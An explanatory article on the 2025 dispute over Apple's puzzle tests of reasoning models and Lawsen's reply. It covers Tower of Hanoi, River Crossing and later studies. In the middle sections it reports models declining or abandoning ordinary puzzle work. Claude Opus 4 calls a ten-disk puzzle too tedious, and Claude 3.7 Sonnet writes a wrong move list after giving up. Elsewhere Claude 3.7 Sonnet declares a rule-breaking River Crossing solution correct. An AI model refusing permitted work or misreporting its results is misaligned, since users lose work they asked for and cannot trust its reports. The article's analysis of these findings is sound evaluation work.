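# "The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking" and the dispute over Apple's puzzle tests of reasoning models

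## What did Apple's paper claim, and where did the reply come from?

In June 2025, six Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tested AI models on four old puzzles at increasing sizes. The paper reported that the models stopped getting the answers right beyond some size, and suggested that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". Within days, Lawsen (2025) published a short reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which attributed the failures to the tests rather than the models. The reply spread widely, and Lawsen then explained that he had meant it as a joke. Apple still dropped some of the puzzles he had objected to when it revised its paper in November 2025. The reply, labelled a "Comment" in its subtitle, has versions dated 10 and 16 June 2025.

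A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a short word or a piece of a longer one. An ordinary model starts answering a question straight away. A reasoning model, which both papers call a "large reasoning model" or LRM, has had further training to write a long chain of working first, in which it tries approaches, checks them and backtracks. The output budget is the maximum number of tokens a model may write in one response. Working and answer both count against it, so a model that writes a lot of working has less room for a long answer.

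Developers mostly test reasoning models on mathematics and coding problems. Shojaee and colleagues distrusted these tests because the questions may have leaked into the training data. They cited the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition. People did better on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, but models did worse, perhaps because they had already seen the older questions. With a puzzle, a researcher can raise the difficulty gradually without changing the rules, and a program can check every step.

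### The four puzzles

Tower of Hanoi has three pegs, with N disks of different sizes stacked on the leftmost peg, largest at the bottom. The solver has to rebuild the stack on the rightmost peg, moving one top disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The standard recursive method moves the top N − 1 disks to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to the rightmost peg, then moves the N − 1 disks on top of it. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution has 2^N − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

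Apple required the whole sequence in writing, a move list. Each entry gives the disk, the peg it leaves and the peg it goes to, and the pegs count from 0. For three disks Shojaee and colleagues give this solution:

```
moves = [[1, 0, 2], [2, 0, 1], [1, 2, 1], [3, 0, 2],
         [1, 1, 0], [2, 1, 2], [1, 0, 2]]
```

Disk 1, the smallest, moves from peg 0 to peg 2. Disk 2 moves to peg 1, and disk 1 moves on top of it. Disk 3 can then make its only move, and the last three entries put disks 2 and 1 back on top of it.

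In Checker Jumping, N red checkers and N blue ones face each other in a row with one empty space between them, and the colours have to change places. A checker can slide forward into the space or jump forward into it over one checker of the other colour, but it can't move backward. The shortest solution has (N + 1)^2 − 1 moves, or 24 with four checkers of each colour. Each of the 2N checkers travels N + 1 places, for a total of 2N(N + 1). Every red has to pass every blue, which takes N^2 jumps of two places each. Slides cover the remaining 2N places, so the total is N^2 + 2N moves, which equals (N + 1)^2 − 1.

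In River Crossing, N actors and their N agents must cross a river in one boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent, on a bank or in the boat, unless the actor's own agent is there too. The boat cannot cross empty. In Apple's version, it held two people for puzzles with two or three pairs and three people for larger puzzles. Two pairs need at least 5 crossings, and three pairs need at least 11.

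Blocks World starts with N lettered blocks in two stacks and an empty third position. Only the top block of a stack may move. The goal is a single stack that alternates blocks from the two original stacks, so both must be fully taken apart. With four blocks, A under B and C under D must become, from the bottom up, D, B, C, A, which takes seven moves. The number of moves grows roughly in proportion to N, far more slowly than in Tower of Hanoi.

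### Apple's tests and findings

Shojaee and colleagues mainly compared reasoning models with ordinary counterparts. They tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its "thinking" mode on and off, and compared R1 with V3, both from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They chose these models because researchers can read their reasoning, which they can't do with OpenAI's models. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini at two effort settings and a smaller model related to R1, but only for accuracy.

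Apple's researchers analysed 25 samples per model at each size of each puzzle, with an output budget of 64,000 tokens for the Claude and DeepSeek models, and filtered out responses that ignored the requested format. A simulator, a program that tracks the puzzle's state, then played each list of moves in order. For each Tower of Hanoi move, it checked that both pegs existed, that the named disk was on top of the starting peg, and that the disk would not land on a smaller one. An attempt counted as correct if it reached the goal, even in more moves than necessary, but one illegal move anywhere made the whole attempt a failure. The simulator also recorded where the first illegal move occurred.

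Zero successes in 25 attempts is compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a true success rate as high as about 11 percent. But the failures persisted as the puzzles grew, so chance is a poor explanation for the overall pattern.

That pattern had three parts, depending on puzzle size. On small puzzles, the ordinary models did about as well as the reasoning models, sometimes better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero or nearly zero, which Shojaee and colleagues called collapse. The reasoning models collapsed at larger puzzle sizes than the ordinary ones did.

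The point at which the models collapsed depended heavily on the puzzle. In Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking on, was nearly perfect at five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing at three pairs, which takes 11, so the number of moves evidently does not explain the difference. The researchers guessed that examples of River Crossing with more than two pairs are scarce on the web, so the models had seen few of them in training.

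As the puzzles grew, the reasoning models wrote more working until they neared the point where their accuracy collapsed. Then they wrote less, although they had plenty of token budget left. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple called this counterintuitive and took it as a limit on how far such models can scale their reasoning. Lawrence Chan, of the AI evaluation group METR, disagreed in an essay quoted by the news site The Decoder. He argued that a model that avoids thousands of error-prone steps and looks for another route is showing "good judgment". Token counts alone are not enough to choose between these readings, because giving up and looking for a shortcut both produce shorter working.

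Two further results seemed to strengthen the case. The team searched Claude's reasoning for candidate solutions and found that on easy puzzles the model often reached a right answer early, then went on exploring wrong ones. On harder puzzles it reached the right answer late, and past the collapse point it never did. The team also put the recursive method for Tower of Hanoi into the prompt, so that a model only had to carry it out, but collapse still came at about the same puzzle size.

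Shojaee and colleagues acknowledged that their puzzles cover "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks", but their title and conclusion are much broader, and the title is what most people saw. According to VentureBeat, a technology news site, the paper spread quickly on X just before Apple's annual developers' conference, and many readers took it as proof that reasoning models do not reason at all. Objections followed almost as quickly. A pseudonymous X user, @scaling01, argued in several threads that Apple had mistaken a shortage of output space for a failure of reasoning.

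### The Comment and the joke

The Comment drew on those threads and made three main objections. Lawsen argued that long Tower of Hanoi answers approach the output limit and that models cut them short on purpose. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a three-person boat, so Apple had scored models as failures on impossible problems. Lawsen also reported that models which scored zero when they had to list the moves could write a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks.

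Among his smaller complaints, Lawsen argued that solution length is a poor measure of difficulty, because each Tower of Hanoi move takes almost no effort to choose. He also pointed out that the Blocks World prompt asked for the *minimum* sequence of moves, although the simulator accepted any sequence that worked, which is much easier to find. Apple's revised version omits the word "minimum" from the prompt.

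The first version of the Comment named two authors, "C. Opus" of Anthropic and "A. Lawsen" of Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker. C. Opus was Claude Opus 4, an AI model. Alex Lawsen worked on AI governance and policy. According to the Comment, Lawsen supplied the general idea, ran the experiments, gave feedback and noticed the River Crossing mistake, and Claude did "the bulk of the writing".

Some news sites missed the joke. VentureBeat presented the Comment as a serious rebuttal and said that asking for programs had "eliminated the collapse entirely". That claim was much stronger than the experiment could support, since Lawsen conceded in a footnote that he had not run enough trials for a statistically strong result. The telecoms trade site RCR Wireless, in *Anthropic fires back*, at first attributed the Comment to the company Anthropic. It later added a correction explaining who C. Opus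 was and noting that Lawsen had since called the exercise a joke.

He did so in a post on Substack, a newsletter platform. Kellogg (2025) reproduced a passage from it in *Bluesky Thread*, a pair of social media posts dated 16 June. A researcher had told Lawsen that conference reviewers regularly see submissions of about this quality. His intended "obvious satire" was apparently indistinguishable from work meant seriously, and he wrote that this was when he realised "I'd messed up". The Decoder reported that he considered the piece full of errors and had found its sudden popularity "kind of scary".

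Defenders of Apple emphasized this. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a critic of neural networks since the 1990s, pointed out in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper* that many people were still passing the Comment around as if it were real. He called it a "Sokal-hoax style joke", after the physicist Alan Sokal, who in 1996 got a deliberately nonsensical article into a cultural studies journal. The comparison is only partly right. Sokal's article contained no sound argument, whereas Kellogg, in the same posts that described the Comment as a joke, said that it had identified "real legit problems" with Apple's paper. His example was the impossible puzzle, in which six pairs must cross a river in a three-person boat. Lawsen's intentions are a good reason not to take the Comment on trust, but they don't affect whether that criticism is correct.

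Lawsen revised the reply rather than withdrawing it. The second version, of 16 June, lists him as sole author. He explains in a footnote that he thought Claude had contributed enough to be first author, but that listing it would break the rules of arXiv, the public repository that hosts both papers. Lawsen also corrected mistakes in his estimate of how many tokens a full move list takes, and moved the original calculation to an appendix. The corrected figures removed much of the support for his first explanation, because most models had collapsed well before their answers could have filled the token budget. He still concluded that Apple had not found any fundamental limit on reasoning, but he changed the argument. In the first version, as quoted by RCR Wireless, Apple's results showed that models "cannot output more tokens than their context limits allow", whereas in the second they show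 that models "have some awareness of their own context limits" and stop early.

### From June to November 2025

- **Early June:** Apple releases the first version of its paper.
- **10 June:** The Comment appears, with Claude Opus as first author.
- **16 June:** Lawsen issues the second version. By the same day his admission that it was satire is circulating on social media.
- **November:** Apple's revised version carries a new appendix that answers its critics.

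The appendix addresses five questions: whether the models ran out of room to write their answers, whether random variation in how they pick each token causes errors in long answers, how the large River Crossing puzzles affect the findings, whether the result about supplying the method holds beyond Tower of Hanoi, and why the models could not use tools such as code. Shojaee and colleagues removed Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They added a run of DeepSeek-R1 without the random variation and a test that gave models a method for Checker Jumping. They kept their main claim, arguing that the models were already failing at sizes well below those they had removed.

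## Did the models fail Tower of Hanoi because they ran out of room?

At 13 disks, a full move list doesn't fit within Apple's 64,000-token output limit, so a score of zero was certain. But most of the models had already collapsed by eight or nine disks, where the list takes up less than a tenth of the limit, so lack of room can't explain those failures. The models may have given up when an answer looked too long, or small errors may have added up over hundreds of moves.

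### How many disks fit

Each move in Apple's format, such as [3, 0, 2], takes about 10 tokens, which Lawsen checked with OpenAI's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The list of moves for N disks therefore takes about 10 × (2^N − 1) tokens. The last column below shows how much of the token budget is left for reasoning about each move after the list is written out once.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens, list written once | Tokens, list written twice | Tokens of working left per move |
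|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 2,540 | 494 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 5,100 | 241 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 20,460 | 53 |
| 11 | 2,047 | 20,470 | 40,940 | 21 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 81,900 | 6 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 163,820 | none |

So 12 disks fit, or 11 if the model writes the list once in its working and again in its answer.

A better form of the objection is that the models lacked room to reason. The blogger thezvi, in *Give Me a Reason(ing Model)*, quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who pointed out that many of Apple's puzzles would need far more than 50,000 tokens of reasoning. The table supports this for the tallest towers. At 12 disks, a model has about six tokens of reasoning per move, fewer than it takes to write the move down. At eight disks it has about 240, which should be plenty.

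The first version of the Comment put the limit much lower. Apple's prompt told models to "always include the corresponding complete list of moves" when exploring solutions in their working. Lawsen took this to mean rewriting the list after every move, so that a model solving N disks would write one move, then two, then three, up to M = 2^N − 1. That makes 1 + 2 + … + M = M(M + 1)/2 written moves, or roughly 5 × (2^N)^2 tokens. Six disks would need about 20,000 tokens and seven about 81,000. On this reading, the token budget ran out almost exactly where the models began to fail, which made the explanation look convincing.

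The calculation contained a slip. The first version gave the limit as 7 to 8 disks, but its formula gives 6 to 7. Lawsen had stated 5 tokens a move and used a formula that assumed 10. (At 5 tokens the answer is about 7.3, which is probably where the published figure came from.)

The more serious problem was that models don't write this way. Commenters pointed out that on large puzzles the models go straight to the final list, and Lawsen accepted this in the second version. He added in a footnote that a human reviewer had suggested the quadratic reading. Claude's draft had correctly assumed that tokens grow in proportion to the number of moves.

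### Do the models choose to stop?

After the corrected arithmetic ruled out a simple lack of room, Lawsen relied instead on the claim that models choose to stop early. His main evidence was an output captured by @scaling01, in which the model wrote that the pattern continued and said it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

@scaling01 reran the puzzle with Apple's prompts. According to the posts thezvi quotes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped reasoning through the moves when there were more than about seven disks. It restated the problem, gave the algorithm and wrote out a list without considering individual steps. Token use peaked at around 9 to 11 disks across the models he tried.

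Lawrence Chan got much the same result when he reran the test for *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, the essay that The Decoder quoted. With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task needed too many tokens to do by hand, gave the correct algorithm, and then produced a wrong list of moves anyway. In the chatbot app, Claude Opus 4 often refused to try, and it called the ten-disk puzzle "extremely tedious and error prone".

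Chan suggests the cause is training. Developers reward reasoning models for solving maths problems and writing working code, but rarely for carrying out an algorithm by hand for hundreds of steps, so a model may well avoid that task even when it could do it. As thezvi put it, failing to do something in one test is only some evidence of being unable to do it. The same post quotes Colin Fraser's opposing argument that anything able to carry out a sequence of logical steps reliably can solve Tower of Hanoi, and that these models had the instructions but didn't carry them out.

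Fraser is right that users can't rely on a system that won't do the steps. But Apple's claim was about a barrier to reasoning, so it matters whether the models tried to complete the steps. The evidence that they didn't is suggestive but weak, because it comes from a small number of informal reruns, mostly of one model, with no count of how often the behaviour occurred.

Apple's own data could have supplied that count, but Shojaee and colleagues kept only responses in the requested format. A flat refusal contains no move list, so the filter would presumably have removed it, and they don't say how many responses were removed. DeepSeek-R1's reported accuracy of 18.2 percent at eight disks is a small sign that the number of samples varied, because with exactly 25 samples the accuracy would be a multiple of 4 percent.

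The filter would also have let through the behaviour Chan described, in which a model writes that the task is too long and then quickly gives a wrong list in the right format. Such a response would count as a failed attempt at the puzzle. Catching these cases requires reading the responses, and Chan suspected that Apple's team had not read many.

### Where the first wrong move falls

In the revised version, Apple's researchers answered the output-limit objection by reporting where the models made their first illegal move. With eight disks, it typically came around move 40 or 50 (the paper gives both figures) out of 255, or about 400 to 500 tokens into the list of moves. With ten disks, it came near move 100 out of 1,023, or about 1,000 tokens in. They also dropped all sizes above 12 disks, where the objection was correct.

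Marcus had already made a similar point in June, in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*. He accepted that some models couldn't fit the longest answers and that Apple should have dealt with this, but he pointed out that the models had also failed at eight disks, where the answer fit well within their limits.

This refutes the original objection and counts against the simplest form of Lawsen's later one. A model that wrote 50 good moves and then stopped would leave an unfinished list with no illegal moves, but Apple found illegal moves. The data can't rule out that the models stopped working carefully, since a hastily written list would also go wrong early.

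### Small errors over many moves

If a model gets each move right with probability p, whatever the size of the tower, its chance of producing a perfect list of M moves is p^M. With p at 99.73 percent, the model succeeds 92 percent of the time at five disks, 50 percent at eight, 25 percent at nine, 6 percent at ten and 0.4 percent at eleven. Each extra disk roughly squares the success rate, because the list is about twice as long. Plotted against the number of disks, performance seems to collapse suddenly, even though the model is equally accurate on every move.

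@scaling01 made this argument in June. The Comment also includes a version of it, in which a model with 99.99 percent accuracy per token has a below 37 percent chance of producing 10,000 tokens, about the length of a ten-disk list, without an error. Lawsen rejected the argument because it assumes that models can't recognise their limits and adapt.

The argument is a good reason not to read a sudden drop in accuracy as a sudden loss of ability, but it doesn't fit Apple's results very well. If the error rate is steady and the first mistake typically comes at move 40 or 50, the model gets roughly 2 percent of its moves wrong. At that rate it would solve five disks only about half the time, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on was nearly perfect there. This comparison is rough, because the typical positions Apple gives for the first mistake aren't tied to one named model. Still, the gap is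 large enough to suggest that errors per move became more common as the towers grew, which is also what we would expect if the models stopped reasoning step by step above seven disks.

Shojaee and colleagues offer more evidence against a steady rate. Models sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 disks, yet got past move 100 with 10. This is odd because the first 1,023 moves of the shortest 12-disk solution are the 10-disk solution. To move 12 disks, the recursive method first moves 11, and to do that it first moves 10, from the same starting peg to the same final one. A model that gets further with 10 disks is therefore failing with 12 on moves it can make.

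Occasional early failures are weak evidence, because a model with a steady error rate of 1 percent per move would make its first mistake within 50 moves about 40 percent of the time. If the pattern holds on average, the individual moves can't be the cause, since they are identical. Apple's researchers take the pattern as a sign that models are fundamentally inconsistent in how they apply a method, but it fits equally well with a model that puts less work into a task that looks longer.

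### What the temperature-zero run can tell us

Some critics blamed the failures on the randomness in how models write. A language model gives every possible next token a probability and then draws one. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and Apple's main tests used a temperature of 1. Over thousands of tokens, a few unlucky draws are likely.

Apple therefore reran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most probable token. R1 then collapsed at eight disks. With random sampling, it had scored 18.2 percent at eight disks and collapsed at nine, so randomness had helped slightly. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that sampling was not the main cause of the collapse.

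That seems right, but it doesn't refute the argument that errors compound. Setting the temperature to zero eliminates random sampling errors but doesn't correct the model's probabilities. Wherever the most probable token is wrong, the model will write it every time, so it still has an error rate.

The run is also less informative than it looks. Apple's setup has only one Tower of Hanoi puzzle for each number of disks, and repeated attempts at temperature zero should be nearly identical, so the run amounts to roughly one trial per size. A single failure at eight disks is unsurprising for a model that otherwise solves that size less than one time in five.

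### Asking for a few moves at a time

If models fail because the answer is too long, asking for fewer moves at a time should help. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested this on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They gave the model the current position of the disks, asked for the next few moves, and started the next request from the resulting position. They ran ten trials at each size from three to ten disks.

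The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. It never had to write a long answer, so the output budget can't explain the failures, and reluctance to write out hundreds of moves becomes a much weaker explanation. This is the best evidence against Lawsen's account, but zero successes in ten trials is compatible with a true success rate as high as 26 percent. Errors can also still compound, because an eight-disk tower needs 255 correct moves however many requests they are spread over.

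The researchers also had two models take turns, each proposing the next few moves after seeing the other's. This did worse, with trouble starting at four disks. In most trials the pair made only legal moves but kept moving disks back and forth indefinitely, using large numbers of tokens. That failure wasn't a case of giving up or running out of room.

### Later tests of long execution

Later work has tried to separate knowing what to do from doing it many times. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that the models Apple tested had the right plan, since they followed it for many moves, but then made mistakes carrying it out. To test execution alone, the researchers gave models a dictionary that assigns numbers to common words, along with a list of words to look up. The models had to keep a running total of the numbers, which requires no planning.

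Their formula assumes a steady error rate. If a model gets each step right with probability p, the number of steps it can complete with probability s is ln(s)/ln(p). A small gain in accuracy per step therefore lets a model complete much longer tasks. At 99.73 percent per step, it has an even chance of completing about 256 steps, almost exactly the number an eight-disk tower requires. At 99.99 percent, it has an even chance of completing about 6,900, enough for 12 disks.

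Real models did worse than the formula. Their accuracy per step fell as the task went on, and changing the temperature didn't change the trend. Part of the decline came from the length of the text, and part came from what Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning, where models made more mistakes when their earlier answers contained mistakes. The reasoning models they tested for this didn't show the effect. Self-conditioning also does little to explain Apple's first wrong moves, because no illegal moves came before them.

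They also measured how many steps a model could do in a single response with at least 80 percent accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Tower of Hanoi takes 127 moves with seven disks and 2,047 with eleven, but the step counts don't convert directly into disks, because Hanoi moves have to be made in order, while numbers can be added in any order. Still, an eighteenfold spread between models released within months of each other is hard to reconcile with a fixed barrier at a few hundred steps. These are all 2025 models, so we can infer little from these figures about the limit at the end of 2026.

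Newer scores without tools are harder to find for Hanoi itself. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) includes the puzzle among 44 tasks and chooses its size to fit each model's output limit. It allows 12 tokens a move and stops at eight disks for a 32,000-token limit, which avoids Apple's mistake with its tallest towers. Without tools, GPT-5's overall accuracy fell by 16.81 percent and the smaller GPT-5-nano's by 43.95 percent. These figures cover the whole benchmark, so they don't show how tall a tower either model could solve.

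In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used a different setup to solve the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without reasoning training, and the model did not run code. Each call asked for one move. The prompt contained a strategy, the current position and the previous move. The model returned its move and the resulting position, both of which went into the next prompt.

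The previous move matters because it identifies the current step in the procedure. One well-known method for an even number of disks moves the smallest disk one peg along on every other turn, always in the same direction, and in between makes the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk. A model given this rule and the previous move has very little to work out. In the test by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, Gemini had to work out how to continue from the position of the disks.

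The system corrected the remaining errors by voting. For each move, it collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. It discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since these were wrong more often. If a model is right with probability p and its errors are independent, requiring a lead of k votes selects the right move with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k). With p at 99.73 percent and k = 3, the system would make about one error in 50 million moves and have a 98 percent chance of finishing all 20 disks, compared with effectively zero without voting.

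The errors weren't perfectly independent. A few moves had unusually high error rates for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. A model writing a single list at temperature zero could get a move like that wrong on every run.

The error rates that Meyerson and colleagues measured beforehand may matter more to the dispute over Apple's paper than the million moves. When models were given the strategy and the current position, they chose moves about as accurately on tall towers as on short ones. So individual moves don't get harder as disks are added, and the failures in Apple's tests must come from doing the moves in one long run, from having to find and keep to a method, or from not attempting the work at all. The experiment doesn't show how much each contributed, because it removed all three at once. The researchers supplied the strategy, and an ordinary program passed along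 the position and counted the votes.

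## Were the river crossing puzzles impossible, and how much does that matter?

The puzzles with six or more pairs were impossible. A boat with two seats can get at most three pairs across, a boat with three seats at most five, and a boat with four seats any number. Apple used three seats for every puzzle with more than three pairs, so we can learn nothing about the models from their scores of zero at six or more pairs. But the mistake can't explain why the models also did badly on smaller puzzles that do have solutions.

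### Why six pairs can't cross

When there are agents on both banks, every actor must be with their own agent, because otherwise they would be with someone else's agent unprotected. Each bank therefore holds only complete pairs, and any crossing that keeps agents on both banks must carry complete pairs. On such a crossing, a three-seat boat can carry only one pair, with the third seat empty.

All the agents start on the left bank, and the boat holds three people, so at most three agents can make the first crossing that includes any agents. Someone then has to bring the boat back. If all those agents return, the group has made no progress. Otherwise one pair returns, which leaves at most two agents on the right. From there the group can only send a pair over and bring a pair back, until all the agents still on the left cross together and leave their actors behind. That crossing is possible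 with five pairs, because three agents remain on the left, but not with six, because four remain and they can't all fit in the boat.

| Pairs | Seats in Apple's tests | Fewest crossings | Legal positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 20 |
| 3 | 2 | 11 | 44 |
| 4 | 3 | 9 | 92 |
| 5 | 3 | 11 | 188 |
| 6 | 3 | no solution | 380 |

A computer search can show that the six-pair case is impossible. Each of the 12 people and the boat can be on either bank, which makes 2^13 = 8,192 positions, of which 380 obey the safety rule. A program starts from the opening position, adds every position that a legal crossing can reach, and repeats until it finds nothing new. The search never reaches the position with everyone on the right bank. Apple's team already had a simulator that checked crossings, so this test would have taken little extra work.

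Lawsen cited a published proof by Efimova (2018), in *River Crossing Problems*, which deals mainly with the better-known missionaries and cannibals puzzle. In that puzzle, cannibals may never outnumber missionaries anywhere missionaries are present. Efimova showed that six missionaries and six cannibals with a three-seat boat can reach only 17 positions (counting how many of each are where, regardless of which individuals they are), and the goal is not one of them.

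The result also applies to Apple's puzzle, whose rule is stricter than the one in missionaries and cannibals. Agents correspond to missionaries and actors to cannibals. Apple's rule requires every actor near an agent to have their own agent there, so actors can't outnumber agents wherever an agent is present. Any solution to Apple's puzzle would therefore also solve missionaries and cannibals, which has no solution with six pairs and three seats. Spahn and Zeilberger (2022), in *Variations on the Missionaries and Cannibals Problem*, give the same limits for two and three seats.

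This was already known before Apple's paper. According to Efimova, the Italian mathematician Luca Pacioli noticed in the early 16th century that four or five couples need a three-seat boat. *LLM+AL* (2025), a paper on language models and planning published five months before Apple's, includes AI pioneer John McCarthy's variation with a three-person boat and notes that five of each can cross "but not six".

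### Apple's correction

Shojaee and colleagues said they removed the larger puzzles because the "puzzle dynamics shift considerably" from six pairs upward, where the best boat has four seats, making the puzzle less suitable for testing planning. That is a strange way to describe puzzles with no solution, and they never state plainly in their reply that the removed puzzles had none.

They defend the finding by noting that performance had mostly collapsed at three pairs, where the first wrong move came as early as the fourth of 11. This is a good answer to the objection, because the three-pair puzzle has a legal solution and four moves are far too few for output limits to matter.

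Lawsen claimed more than the proof established. He wrote that models scored zero "for correctly recognizing unsolvable problems", but he gave no example of a model doing so. Apple's format filter would probably have removed a response that only said the puzzle was impossible. The zeros more likely came from models that listed crossings anyway, since any list that gets everyone across in an impossible puzzle must break a rule.

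Still, the correction leaves less evidence than it might seem. Four sizes remain, but the smallest, with two actors and two agents, is barely a test because Apple's prompt included a complete five-move solution to show the required format. Models had to find their own solutions only for the puzzles with three, four and five pairs.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed the two-pair puzzle in a sample of its reasoning that Apple's researchers reprint. It tried sending actor 2 and agent 2 across and bringing agent 2 back, which is how the solution in the prompt begins. It then rejected this because actor 1 would be with agent 2 "without A1", although agent 1 was on the same bank. Later it accepted a list in which the third crossing does leave actor 1 with the wrong agent, and declared that the solution met every requirement. We can't tell from one sample how often this happened, but here the model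 failed to check a simple rule, and the failure had nothing to do with length or impossible puzzles.

### Testing only the solvable puzzles

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, whose Tower of Hanoi tests are described above, also reran River Crossing on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used only solvable puzzles, with 2 to 100 pairs and boats with 2 to 4 seats, and ran each combination ten times.

Gemini had little trouble with the two-seat and four-seat puzzles, and it reliably solved even the one with 100 pairs, which takes nearly 200 crossings. But it struggled with the three-seat puzzle at four pairs, which takes 9 crossings, and did worst at five pairs, which takes 11. It also used the most tokens at five pairs.

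The 100-pair puzzle is easy because a four-seat boat holds two complete pairs. One pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time, returning after each trip for the next. Everyone is always with their own agent, so the safety rule is never broken. The ferry pair has 99 other pairs to deliver, which takes 99 crossings out and 98 back, or 197 in total. For N pairs, the total is 2N − 3, the figure Spahn and Zeilberger give for missionaries and cannibals. Once a model finds this method, it only has to repeat the same two crossings and change the number of the passenger pair.

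The result shows that a 2025 reasoning model could write a list of almost 200 moves without an illegal one, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that such models break down after a certain number of steps. It shows very little about planning, because a model that can't search through possibilities at all could still pass if it found the ferry trick. Apple's researchers therefore had a point when they said that a four-seat boat changes the problem. The extra seat makes the six-pair puzzle solvable, but also easier than the five-pair one.

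It doesn't clear the models Apple tested, either. The abstract by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues attributes Apple's River Crossing failures to unsolvable puzzles, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed at three pairs, and the researchers did not retest Claude or DeepSeek-R1. Their more useful result for this question is the small one. Gemini could solve three pairs with two seats, the same puzzle on which Apple had reported a collapse, so that failure was not common to all reasoning models even in 2025. (Ten trials are few, and a perfect ten out of ten would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 74 percent.)

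The researchers suggest that five pairs with three seats was so hard because it has very few solutions, each needing precise planning, and they compare it to the narrow band of hardest cases found in other search problems. The proof above supports part of this, since at five pairs the last three agents exactly fill the boat. But the number of solutions can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini did better on the classic puzzle of three missionaries, three cannibals and two seats, which has fewer. Spahn and Zeilberger count 4 solutions to the classic puzzle and 25 for five of each with three seats, treating the people in each group as interchangeable.

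Familiarity is a more likely reason. The original form of the puzzle has three couples and a two-seat boat. Efimova traces it to a collection from about the year 800, and researchers have used it to illustrate AI methods since the early 1960s. Its solution must appear many times in any large body of web text.

That weakens Apple's explanation that examples with more than two pairs are scarce on the web. They may be scarce for four or five pairs, or for the version with actors and agents, but probably not for three pairs. If Claude had seen the classic solution many times, it failed to recognise the same puzzle with different characters.

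Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also made a slip. In their discussion, they write that puzzles with three seats and more than five pairs have a "broader solution space", but a few pages earlier they give a rule under which these puzzles have no solutions.

### Is a longer solution a harder one?

Apple's researchers measured difficulty by the fewest moves a puzzle needs, which they call compositional depth. Lawsen objected that a long solution can consist of easy moves.

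The objection is right, although he had trouble supporting it. In the first version of the Comment, a table gave River Crossing solutions a length of about 4N moves for N pairs and called the puzzle NP-hard, meaning that no known method stays fast as the problem grows. Neither entry fits Apple's puzzle. For four pairs, the formula gives 16 crossings, but the true figure is 9. NP-hardness describes problems that can grow without limit, but Apple's three-seat puzzles have no solutions beyond five pairs. Even with bigger boats, the search is small, because there are only 6N + 2 legal positions, ignoring who is who. Efimova lists all 26 of them for four pairs.

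In the second version, Lawsen removed the River Crossing row from his table and changed the Blocks World row. The first version had placed Blocks World in PSPACE, a class that includes problems thought to be harder than those in NP. The new row lists finding a nearly shortest solution as taking time proportional to the number of blocks, and finding the shortest as NP-hard. This is better, but it describes the standard puzzle, in which every block can have its own stack. Apple allowed only three stacks, so a model never has more than six possible moves at each step, whereas Lawsen's table lists the number of choices as growing with the square of N.

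Apple's own data support this point better than either table. Shojaee and colleagues report that models succeeded in more than half of their attempts at Tower of Hanoi puzzles that take around 100 moves, but consistently failed River Crossing and Checker Jumping puzzles that take far fewer. They accept that solution length is a poor guide to difficulty across different puzzles, and say they use it mainly to track a model's behaviour within a single puzzle.

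Solution length is not a very good measure of difficulty for River Crossing. The fewest crossings needed for two, three, four and five pairs are 5, 11, 9 and 11. The number falls at four pairs because the boat gains a seat, yet the revised paper still describes the growth as "near-linear". If accuracy drops between three and four pairs, the cause must be something other than length, since the solution gets shorter.

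Apple's researchers responded to the suggestion that River Crossing is harder because it offers more choices at each step. They argue that such comparisons concern large puzzles, and that at the sizes where models failed, an 11-move crossing has a far smaller search space than a 255-move Tower of Hanoi. A count of legal positions supports this. Eight disks on three pegs have 3^8 = 6,561 legal positions, while three pairs and a boat have 44.

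But a model that knows the method for Tower of Hanoi doesn't search those arrangements, so their number has little to do with how hard it finds the puzzle. The small number for River Crossing matters more, because a careful solver could write out all 44 positions, and the crossings between them, in a small part of a 64,000-token budget. A model that fails at three pairs has missed a solution that patient trial and error would find, which is better evidence of a weakness in reasoning than a mistake somewhere in a thousand disk moves.

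### The word "minimum" in the Blocks World prompt

Lawsen worried that a model taking this word seriously might spend many tokens looking for a shorter solution when it already had a good one.

In their replies to critics, Shojaee and colleagues do not mention its removal or say whether they reran the puzzle with the new wording. Elsewhere in the revised version, they still describe the goal of Blocks World as finding the minimum number of moves.

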